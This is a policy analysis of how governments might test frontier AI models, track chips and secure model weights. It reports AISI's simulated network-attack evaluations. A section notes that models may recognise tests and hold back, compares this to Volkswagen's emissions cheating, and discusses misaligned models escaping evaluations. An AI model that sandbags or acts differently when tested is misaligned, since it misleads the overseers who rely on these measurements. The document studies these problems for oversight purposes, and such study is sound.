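| CAISI, 2026 | About $15 million | Present work, including the loan |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | Faster tests of new models, more work on Chinese ones |
| Institute for Progress, limited version | $26 million | Basic tests and standards |
| Institute for Progress, full version | $84 million | 184 staff and all tasks in the Action Plan |
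| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million | A larger CAISI |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million | Larger staff and secure computing, plus $155–275 million to set up |
| AISI | About $80–90 million | Present work, as the two ratios imply |

The president's request predates Mythos Preview. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June a House committee advanced a bill that would put CAISI into law. Transformer expects the bill to raise the budget to only $20 million. In the Noahpinion post, the Institute for Progress calls its own figure a minimum and thinks managing a response to automated AI R&D would take much more.

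### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's best-known test, "The Last Ones", shows what such a laboratory can measure. It simulates a company's computer network with weaknesses that experts built in. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must explore the network, break into machines, steal passwords and move from one computer to another. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the task.

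*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the model runs as an agent, repeatedly reasoning, issuing a command and reading the result. It has standard hacking tools and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. When the record of its work grows too long, the software condenses it so that the model can continue. The 32 steps form nine milestones, so a model gets credit for partial progress.

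AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish one of AISI's two simulated attacks. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the other simulation, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

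Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. If the attempts are independent, 3 successes in 10 fit a true rate between about 7 and 65 per cent, and 6 in 10 fit a rate between 26 and 88 per cent. Ten straight failures are even harder to interpret, because a model that succeeds in one attempt in ten on average would still fail all ten about 35 per cent of the time. Testers would need 29 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing such a model succeed at least once, which could take 2.9 billion tokens for one model on one test. A larger token limit might also change the result. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper by AISI researchers, found that performance kept rising as models used more computation, with no plateau.

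The simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones because it has no defenders and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once somebody has given it access. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, calculates that a human expert would do the job faster, more cheaply and more reliably. He wrote before the May results, and his comparison matters less for an attacker who has no expert to hire. It still shows that a model can pass a test without yet being the best tool for a criminal.

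Later models have scored close to the maximum on such tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, gave OpenAI's newest model 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, compared with 94 per cent for its predecessor. The evasion score hardly changed, rising from 51 per cent to 52, and the model did not break into any fully hardened target. AISI's undefended networks do not test evasion. AISI is building harder simulations with active defenders, partly because Mythos Preview already solves AISI's six longest standalone tasks every time.

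### What each family wants to learn

| Family | Question for the testers | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Is a model dangerous even though its training stayed under the cap? | The treaty's technical body and Executive Council |
| Slowdown | Has a model reached an agreed threshold or ceiling? | The governments and companies that control the pace |
| Race | What can rivals' models do, and which models threaten national security? | The White House, the military and intelligence agencies |
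| Diffusion | How does AI fail or help attackers in practice? | Regulators, businesses and the public |

Governments could enforce a halt largely without these tests. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would enforce the cap on training mainly by counting chips and checking training runs, and would need tests only to adjust the cap. Governments that want to halt only after a model has shown some dangerous ability could also use tests to decide when to do so.

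Slowdown plans need continual testing to enforce limits such as the ceiling in *AI 2040*. OpenAI's recent proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, would similarly require companies to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity allows comparisons between companies, but somebody still has to work out which level is dangerous.

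CAISI's mandate fits the race family best, because it includes assessing Chinese models and guarding against what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. AISI's work on hacking fits the diffusion family well, since businesses can install security updates without holding any view on superintelligence. A government could not learn from either body's published hacking tests whether a model can automate AI research, which is what most supporters of a slowdown want to know. The thresholds that the Institute for Progress proposes would depend on a test of that ability.

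One laboratory could make most of these measurements, because the same secure computers and many of the same staff could test whether a model can hack, help with weapons or do research. One institution would find it much harder to act on all the results. Intelligence agencies would want to keep a weakness in a Chinese model secret, while regulators and businesses would want to know about it. Beijing would have no reason to trust an office working for American dominance, so a treaty would need its own testers or joint ones.

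Promoting AI also conflicts with evaluating it. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed support for AI adoption first among CAISI's focus areas, which gives CAISI some reason to go easy on American models. The Federation of American Scientists makes a related objection to the administration's current framework, in which the same officials set the standards and check models against them, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It suggests that federally funded independent research centres assess the standards. A sensible division of labour would leave measurement to a shared laboratory and decisions to the bodies that each plan already proposes.

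### Access that companies can withdraw

CAISI can examine an American company's unreleased model only if the company agrees. A company that dislikes a report could make the next test harder to arrange, so testers have a reason to soften their criticism. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it possible that theft has given China fuller access to American models than the American government has.

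The developer also chooses which version to hand over. Epoch AI explains that people disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 partly because they had tested different versions under the same name. AISI's results for Mythos improved between April and May without a new release. A test before release may also come too late for automated AI R&D, because a company can use a model for its own research long before selling it.

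Companies have reasons to cooperate. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, and it complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing what standards other developers follow. The Institute for Progress would place CAISI staff inside the companies, where they could see internal research. It would also have CAISI pay for some of the companies' safety work, such as computing for alignment teams. The placements would help the government learn more about the companies' work, but the payments might make its testers less independent, since they would be examining companies that were also their partners.

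### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen once sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cut emissions only during them. Outside researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI model that can tell a test from real use could cause the same problem, even if its developer never intended it. A test network without any defenders, for example, may be fairly easy to recognise as artificial.

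Success in AISI's simulation is still good evidence that a model can carry out the attack, unless the model exploited a flaw in the test. A poor score is ambiguous, because the model may have been unable to go further or may have held back. Tests of behaviour provide weaker evidence than tests of ability, because a model that is able to behave well in a test may not do so elsewhere. In their Asterisk essay, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team all expect AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations do not detect.

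### Political control and concentrated power

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. The centre has still issued some guidance under its new name.

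In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that three senior officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISI's leaders to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring the centre influence and money, and the episode over Mythos and Fable suggests that it needs influence. AISI is also close to its government but publishes detailed results that outsiders can criticise, so the end of CAISI's publication is a more serious loss than its change of office. Taylor, who set CAISI up, argues for public, standardised tests partly so that people can interpret the results for themselves.

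Experts in government could also help a president seize control of the AI industry, a risk that Marsh accepts because he fears secretive company leaders more. His proposed committee of Congress would reduce this risk, because members with different views would have access to the same information as the president. The export controls on Anthropic's models suggest that a White House can act forcefully against a company without much help from the government's testers. A lack of government expertise is therefore a weak protection against abuse, although staff placed inside companies would make a takeover easier.

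### How far the measure holds up

A government that knows what AI models can do is better off under all four sets of assumptions, and even the full version of CAISI would cost very little by federal standards. The plans differ in how much they rely on tests that find no danger. A halt keeps its cap on training even if every test finds none. A diffusion plan relies mainly on defences that work whether or not testers spot a danger in advance. A slowdown plan allows companies to continue until a test shows they have reached a threshold, so a missed danger could do the most damage under that plan. A race plan has the same weakness if officials treat a test that finds no danger as permission to go faster.

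Evaluation capacity is therefore useful for discovering dangers but doubtful as a way to certify that a model is safe. A blind trial, in which developers gave official testers a mix of ordinary models and models trained to hide a dangerous skill, could change that judgement in either direction. If the testers reliably found the hidden skill, governments could rely on their results more confidently during a slowdown. If they did no better than chance, a clean result would not be evidence that a model was safe, and a government that relied on it might be worse off than one with no testers. Proof that officials had changed or buried a finding to suit a policy would similarly undermine confidence in the results, and outsiders are less likely to discover such interference while CAISI's assessments remain unpublished.

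## Tracking chips and computing power

Official testers can examine only the models they know about. Compute tracking is meant to show where someone could be training others. Advanced chips are easier to track than software or ideas because few companies design them, few factories can make them, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a power plant produces.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party more confidence that another is following agreed rules. For compute, such mechanisms must show that owners use their declared chips as they claim and that nobody has a large stock of undeclared chips.

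### Following a chip from factory to data centre

A tracking system starts with sales records. Under Plan A, the slowdown set out in *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments would let chip companies sell only to licensed customers and would send auditors to the factories. Older chips outside the giant data centres are harder to find. According to Astral Codex Ten, investigators would trace them through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer.

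Sales records show the first buyer, who may pass the chips on to someone else. American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers containing $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. The case is the largest in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of how much computing power smugglers have brought into China.

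A registry would also record later owners and where they keep their chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, but a registry with regular updates would require the company to explain it. Such a registry would still not show who uses the chips. American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries, and the registry would list those under the data centre's owner.

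A chip can also help confirm where it is. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the key. A chip that is switched off can't reply, so a missing reply is a reason to send an inspector. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025 to require location checks on exported chips.

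*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres, and sorts them partly by how much access they need. Analysts can study satellite images, electricity use and customs data with little or no help from the country they suspect. Inspectors need that country's permission, but they can count chips and compare serial numbers with the registry. But a single visit may not be enough. Nvidia had to send staff to inspect the installation of one broker's $120 million order because of its size, yet Epoch AI lists the order among alleged cases of smuggling.

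### Checking what the chips are doing

Even after an inspector finds a chip, it could still be used to train a forbidden model. A Noahpinion post by writers from the Institute for Progress outlines four ways to check how a data centre uses its chips without exposing all its secrets.

The chip itself can report what code it is running. It measures the code and signs the result with its secret key, and the checker compares the report with a list of permitted programs. AI chips already have some of the hardware for this, but the Institute for Progress thinks it could be vastly better. The checker also has to be confident that the owner, who has physical access to the chip, has not tampered with it, and has to trust the chip's designer. The Chinese government might therefore not be convinced by a report from an American chip.

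Re-running a sample of the work requires less trust in the chip. The operator commits in advance to a record of what the data centre did, usually with a cryptographic fingerprint that would expose later changes. The checker picks pieces of the record at random, runs them again on separate computers and compares the results. If the checker re-runs a share q of all jobs and the operator has falsified n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

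1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If checkers re-run one job in a thousand, they catch an operator who falsifies 1,000 jobs about 63 per cent of the time, and one who falsifies 5,000 about 99 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the record includes every job. Checkers can test this with network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. Traffic that matches no recorded job would point to hidden work.

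An AI system that both sides trust could also inspect sensitive information inside the data centre. It might read code that the operator would never show a foreign inspector and report only whether the code complied with the agreement. Both sides would first need to be sure that nobody had tampered with the system.

Power meters are the simplest option. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so their electricity use rises and falls together. When a data centre serves customers, its electricity use depends more on demand. A meter can therefore suggest which kind of work is under way without reading any data. It offers weaker evidence than a re-run because an operator could disguise the pattern by running useless calculations.

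None of these methods is ready for an agreement between rivals. The Institute for Progress calls the field immature and estimates, optimistically, that barely 50 people work on it worldwide. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop on the subject organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. About 40 people attended, including Romeo Dean, who co-wrote Plan A. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, hosted on MIRI's website, describes a design based on re-running random samples. Engineers could in principle add it to existing data centres with off-the-shelf parts, and confidential data would stay inside the building. But its designers are still looking for flaws on paper and have not yet attacked it in a laboratory.

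Astral Codex Ten expects the technology for Plan A to take one or two years. Dave Friedman is more sceptical, and reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's own assessment lists core work, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, as not started or not on track. The scenario allows about three years to get from prototypes to near-complete accounting of the world's AI compute. The Institute for Progress warns that without progress on this work, "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it. To speed up the work, it wants CAISI, the American testing centre, to lead a consortium with industry that would fund technical teams, run prize competitions and build data centres designed for verification.

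The equipment seems affordable. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise the case for Plan A in their notes to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. By their account, about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, or $10–100 million for one costing $10 billion.

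Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates the cost of one component. Taps on the connections between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price, while optical taps on the much busier cables inside would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. Plan A's range is therefore plausible if most monitoring takes place at the boundary, but may be too low if inspectors also need to see traffic between the chips.

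### How much computing power could stay hidden

Plan A expects investigators to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent would be far more chips if it means a share of the world's stock than if it means a share of one country's. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. It puts this at about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's, which implies roughly 22 million H100-equivalents worldwide and 2 million in China.

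The table shows what hidden stocks of chips of different sizes could do. It assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed, and that all the chips in a stock work on a single training run. The first run in the table is at the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and the second is ten times larger.

| Hidden stock | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP |
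|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of China's chips | 30,000 | 23 hours | 10 days |
| 1.5% of the world's chips | 330,000 | 2 hours | 21 hours |
| All chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 1 hour | 11 hours |

Even the smallest of these stocks could exceed the treaty's limit in a day. A registry with 98.5 per cent coverage would therefore not be enough to enforce a halt without other ways to find secret projects.

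The same gap is much less serious for Plan A, which depends mainly on a secret project falling behind the open ones. If 1.5 per cent of the world's compute were hidden, the monitored data centres would have about 66 times as much. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that OpenAI needed about 25,000 graphics processors to train GPT-4, but that a leading model might need millions of chips by 2030. A secret project with 30,000 chips could repeat work from several years earlier but would have trouble catching up. For this reason, Plan A estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach dangerous AI.

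A large cluster would also be hard to hide. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, 330,000 H100s would draw about 460 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. The owner could spread the chips over hundreds of buildings, but slow connections between the buildings would hold back training. The estimates in the table are therefore more realistic for 30,000 chips, which need about 42 megawatts, than for the larger stocks.

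Tracking chips becomes less effective as training methods improve. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take less than the treaty's limit in a little over two years. After about three and a half years, a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest the treaty would leave unmonitored, could train it in a year.

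Plan A is more exposed to this problem than the draft treaty in one respect, because it would have companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models, and a secret project could read it. The plan would slow work on algorithms and rely for most progress on additional chips, which a secret project would lack. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project announced the plan, one participant thought researchers would probably still find an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute. If the first participant is right, a registry would delay superintelligence but could not prevent it.

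### One registry in four uses

Under a halt, inspectors would use the registry to identify which chips to move into monitored facilities and later to help check that the chips had stayed there. The registry would have to include small clusters as well as large data centres. Inspectors would treat an unexplained gap as a possible sign of a secret project.

A verified slowdown needs two governments to share a chip registry and trust it about equally. The registry's coverage can be less complete, but it must be combined with checks on how the chips are used, because most of them would be training or running models under a ceiling that rises over time. Each government would regulate its own companies and let the other confirm the results.

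CSIS describes American export controls as half of a strategy to widen the country's lead in compute. The other half is domestic industrial policy and partnerships abroad. American officials enforcing the controls mainly need to know who buys chips abroad and whether the chips are still there. A missing chip would lead to a criminal investigation or a refused licence. Officials would also want to keep their sources secret from China, but a shared registry would require them to show China their evidence.

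Supporters of diffusion may see little need for these measures. If AI is an ordinary technology, most buyers of chips are hospitals, universities and businesses, and a rule covering 16-chip clusters would burden many of them to prevent a danger that these supporters think unlikely. They might still find ownership records useful for measuring how few companies control the world's computing power. A yearly survey of large owners would be enough for that, without location checks or inspectors.

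One agency could keep the database for the first three uses. Agreeing on one set of rules for who may read it would be harder, because the deal requires openness towards China and the export controls require some secrecy.

### What export controls do to a later registry

A registry for export enforcement is also less accurate if chip holders have a reason to hide their chips. Epoch AI counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in public allegations of diverted or missing chips, about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. Its central estimate, which includes undetected smuggling, is 660,000. On that estimate, a registry built only from legal sales and Chinese production would miss about a third of China's compute, compared with 1.5 per cent in Plan A. The share missed would be about 19 per cent on Epoch AI's lowest estimate and about 57 per cent on its highest.

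In April 2025, Washington began to require export licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. Epoch AI writes that this increased the incentive to smuggle chips, and it cites a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips entered China illegally by July. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the think tank CNAS, argues that better enforcement can curtail smuggling but that existing laws make it hard to collect detailed data.

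Controls can still reduce the number of chips China has. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reported that three Chinese companies had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion. It quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". By Epoch AI's conversion, that order was equivalent to about 200,000 H100s, compared with about 44,000 for the smuggled chips in the Financial Times report. Smuggling probably replaced only part of what the controls kept out, although some of the order may have arrived before the restriction and the newspaper could not count every smuggled chip.

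The controls might therefore leave China with fewer chips but more of them unrecorded. An American official who wants a larger lead could reasonably accept that trade-off. It is worse for someone planning a treaty, because unrecorded chips make a treaty fragile. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's list of useful policies includes "enforcing or repealing export controls". A registry would probably be more accurate under either policy than under rules that smugglers can easily evade. A treaty could also offer an amnesty to owners who declare smuggled chips by a certain date.

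According to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, the Chinese government is preparing a five-year programme in which at least 80 per cent of the technology, including AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers. China wanted technological independence for reasons beyond American export controls. Limited production may delay the programme, but if it succeeds, American sales records will cover a shrinking share of China's compute. A joint registry could still include the new chips if Beijing consented, because China has few advanced chip factories and auditors could monitor them. However, the United States would have less to offer in return for that consent, because China would need relief from export controls less once it made its own chips.

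### Who judges an anomaly

Two governments can agree on how many chips are missing from a registry but disagree about whether the cause is a clerical error, a stolen shipment or the start of a secret project. Friedman argues that rivals would have to trust each other's first declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds to the worry about spying because it predicts that rivals will sabotage threatening AI projects, and a list of data centres could help them choose targets.

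False alarms could be common even if everyone is honest. If a checker re-runs a million jobs a day and technical faults make one honest job in a million produce a different result, the system raises about one false alarm a day. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the checker treated every bug as a deliberate violation, and compares the danger to the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. It recommends testing the system for typical false alarms before anyone relies on it. The two sides would also agree in advance on a procedure in which the operator discloses more and more information until investigators can tell whether a fault or cheating caused the anomaly.

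Someone still has to make the final decision in such a procedure. The Executive Council in MIRI's draft treaty decides by consensus, which would be difficult to reach if the suspect were the United States or China. Plan A has no single global regulator, so each government would have to judge the other's explanation for itself. A wrong judgement could break the deal, and Kokotajlo wants the data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if that happens.

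Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, such as managed access to declared civilian data centres, limited inspections and export-control relief that depends on compliance. Both governments could then learn how often honest operators set off alarms, and practise settling disputes, while a mistake would lose them only a small concession.

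## Protecting model weights from theft

A chip registry can help inspectors find a secret training run, but someone who copies a finished model doesn't need to train one. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), building a leading model takes data, know-how and a great deal of computing power. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only enough chips to run the model and its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND thought a thief might infer the architecture from the weights, and estimated that running the model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

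A developer cannot monitor or recover a stolen copy of its model. A country two years ahead would lose its lead as soon as a rival had the stolen model running. A thief would not be bound by the developer's licence and could run the model without any safeguards. Someone could still steal existing models during a pause on training. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and 16 of those chips have about 1.3 terabytes of memory. Leading models take up terabytes, but a thief could perhaps run one of the smaller ones without inspectors knowing.

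### RAND's five security levels

The RAND team interviewed more than 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It defined each security level by the attackers a system should be able to stop, and each level includes the requirements of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL-1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products and sensible settings |
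| SL-2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Good industry practice throughout, with every copy of the weights under watch |
| SL-3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and disloyal staff | Few people with access, software that lets them use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
| SL-4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Critical protections in hardware, isolated storage, limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
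| SL-5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The higher security levels interfere with ordinary work. Some experts thought a company had to limit access to a few dozen people at most to protect its weights, while others called such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. Companies also have to keep their models online for customers. In 2024 RAND believed that no combination of off-the-shelf products and standard practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

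The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed far more about SL-4 and SL-5. At the extremes, some thought the SL-3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND defines SL-5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations by those states, so a company that met every requirement would still not have proved that its weights were safe.

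### Where companies stand and what more would cost

AI companies do not publish their security levels, so customers and governments have no public rating to compare with outsiders' judgements. One such judgement comes from *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker estimates that most leading developers are finishing SL-2 and moving into SL-3, and that a few may have begun on SL-4. Another comes from Institute for Progress writers, who wrote on Noahpinion in August 2026 that well-resourced states could steal weights and that AI companies could not prevent it.

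In 2024, RAND considered SL-5, the top security level, not yet possible and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites that finding as a reason to think private companies may be unable to keep very powerful AI secure by themselves. The first version of a standard for this level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the original RAND report, proposes a national effort to reach SL-5. He warns that AI models will increasingly help weaker attackers as well.

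The Institute for Progress wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to write guidelines for companies, and wants the government to build a model facility at SL-4 or SL-5. Companies could move their most sensitive weights there in an emergency. Noahpinion quotes RAND's estimate that such a data centre would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept and $277–345 million at enterprise scale. The smaller version would cost about half of what the institute wants CAISI to spend in a year.

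These sums would not secure the whole industry. Even if the full $345 million were spent on chips, it would buy only about 11,000 H100s at 2025 prices, a tiny fraction of the world's stock. Bringing the companies' own research sites up to the same standard would cost far more, partly because the companies would have to redesign data centres and slow down their researchers.

### What each family would protect

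Supporters of a halt need to keep existing models secure for as long as the halt lasts. If it lasted for decades, thieves would have better tools, and cheaper chips would make a stolen copy easier to run.

A government or company can slow down without losing its lead only if rivals can't steal its best model. The Institute for Progress warns that even a two-year American lead would remain fragile, because someone could always steal the leading model. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, adds that leaked weights would speed up secret projects and make misuse easier. It says neither would necessarily be fatal, but strong protection will probably become necessary once AI systems match top human experts.

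Supporters of a race want to keep model weights from rival states, and *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for keeping weights from terrorists. A model that could fully automate AI research would be the most valuable to steal, because a foreign government could use it to train the next model. Noahpinion therefore predicts that foreign governments will prioritize stealing such a model.

Supporters of diffusion plans have the weakest reason to spend heavily on security, because they expect capabilities to spread anyway and many of them value open models. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, published after Meta released its open model Llama 2 in 2023, quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology objecting to policymakers who discuss weights "like munitions rather than a medium." He was praising a Stanford policy brief that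 had found little evidence so far that open models added to existing risks. The brief predates models such as Mythos Preview, so it is a poor guide to the danger of releasing them.

People who consider AI an ordinary technology still have commercial reasons to oppose theft, just as banks and drug companies do to protect their trade secrets. Those reasons would justify SL-2 or SL-3, but probably not eight layers of defence.

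### How strong security could backfire

Marsh doubts the value of SL-5 data centres partly because they might hide an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems inside one company rapidly build better successors. A few executives might be the only people who knew. He writes that "bad security is kind of like transparency", because foreign spies might detect the explosion in a poorly guarded building, and their government could then protest or demand a deal.

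He also worries that better security could give governments more reason to race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gains 10 points from having a better model than its rival and loses 3 points by developing it. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival will steal the model immediately, the expected gain is 2 points, which is less than the 3 lost, so the project isn't worthwhile. If better security cuts the chance of theft to 10 per cent, the expected gain rises to 9 points, and the government has good reason to race.

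The example fits governments better than companies because it assumes that a stolen model is worth nothing to its developer. That may be nearly true when the model's value is a military advantage, but a company can still sell its model to customers after a foreign intelligence agency steals it. Companies have also kept racing even though, by the estimates above, a capable state could probably defeat their security, so weak protection does not seem to discourage them much.

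Theft is also a poor substitute for transparency because only the thief learns anything. If Beijing stole an American model, Congress and outside researchers would know no more than before, and Beijing would have the dangerous model as well as the information. Marsh's worry about secrecy still stands, since a rival's spies may be the only outsiders able to notice what is being kept secret. That is a reason to create a better source of information before making research sites harder to penetrate.

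It applies much less to a facility of the size the Institute for Progress proposes, which would have too few chips for a secret race to superintelligence. The pilot would run finished models, not train new ones.

### Publishing research while guarding weights

Plan A would keep weights secret and make nearly everything else public. Its supplement on transparency separates data centres that serve customers from research centres, where companies train models and run experiments. In the research centres, the weights would go into a database that no one, including the companies' own staff, could view directly. Code, experiments and the models' written reasoning would go into another database. Anyone could request material from this second database, and the centre would publish whatever it released.

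The plan would limit outgoing data from a research centre to about one megabyte per second, and users would bid for a share. The limit would not be enough alone, because a thief with the whole connection could copy a one-terabyte model in less than twelve days. But a public record would also show everything that left, and a thief who disguised the weights as 1 per cent of the traffic would need more than three years. The plan is weaker at protecting finished models, which have to travel from the research centres to the customer centres over a much faster connection.

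*AI 2040 transparency plan* compares this proposal with two more secretive ones and estimates how much progress in algorithms would leak under each.

| Proposal | What outsiders could see | Share of algorithms likely to leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code and experiments | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments had approved and partly redacted | About 47% |
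| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, with researchers and auditors confined to the site | About 14% |

The team behind these figures calls them very rough and says its members are not security experts. It prefers the first proposal because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects. Officials judging a new model today often have to rely on the company they regulate. Under total transparency, rival companies and academics could check the evidence too. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms if competitors could copy them at once.

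Algorithms are much harder to guard than weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain that weights are a single digital object, while an insight can be in code, documents and people's memories, and someone can sometimes pass it on in a short conversation. They therefore base their five levels of protection on compartmentalisation, which means telling each person only what their job requires. At the top two levels, a company might need isolated sites and limits on travel, remote work and communication.

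Compartmentalisation would create the secrecy that Marsh fears. A company can secure its weights and still let auditors question its researchers, but it can't hide its algorithms without restricting what those researchers may say. Security therefore conflicts with openness much more for algorithms than for weights.

Publishing algorithms is also risky. One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan expects a very efficient algorithm, and if open research produced it, nobody would need to steal the weights. The AI Futures Project also expects leading companies and much of the American government to oppose total transparency. A halt mostly avoids the choice between publishing research and hiding it, because there would be little new research.

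The Institute for Progress has a less radical proposal, which distinguishes open science from open weights. It wants companies to publish more about how AI improves, as OpenAI did in 2020 when it described GPT-3's architecture, data and training. The institute's writers argue on Noahpinion that leading companies in the United States and China already understand most of the general trends, so publishing them would hardly affect the balance between the two countries. They would allow exceptions for breakthroughs and keep this kind of disclosure voluntary. That is easier for companies to accept, but a company with a rapid secret advance could decline to publish.

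### What secure weights cannot stop

A rival can learn from a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anyone with access to the better model can collect its answers, so securing the weights does not prevent distillation. According to Noahpinion, an industry estimate suggests that countering distillation by Chinese companies could add about seven months to the American lead of about eight months. AI companies benefit from a high estimate because they want the government's help against copying. A model also gains less from distillation if it is much smaller than the original, which is one reason the institute supports limits on China's chips.

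Capabilities also spread through independent work. Open models trail the leaders by about as much as Chinese ones do, and the institute's writers expected Chinese organisations to have models as capable as Mythos Preview by the end of 2026. They think training efficiency may improve tenfold or more each year. At a tenfold rate, matching a model that cost $200 million to train would cost $20 million after one year and $2 million after two. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use, it would still cost about $22 million after two years. Weight security therefore delays the spread of capabilities, and the delay is most valuable for the newest models.

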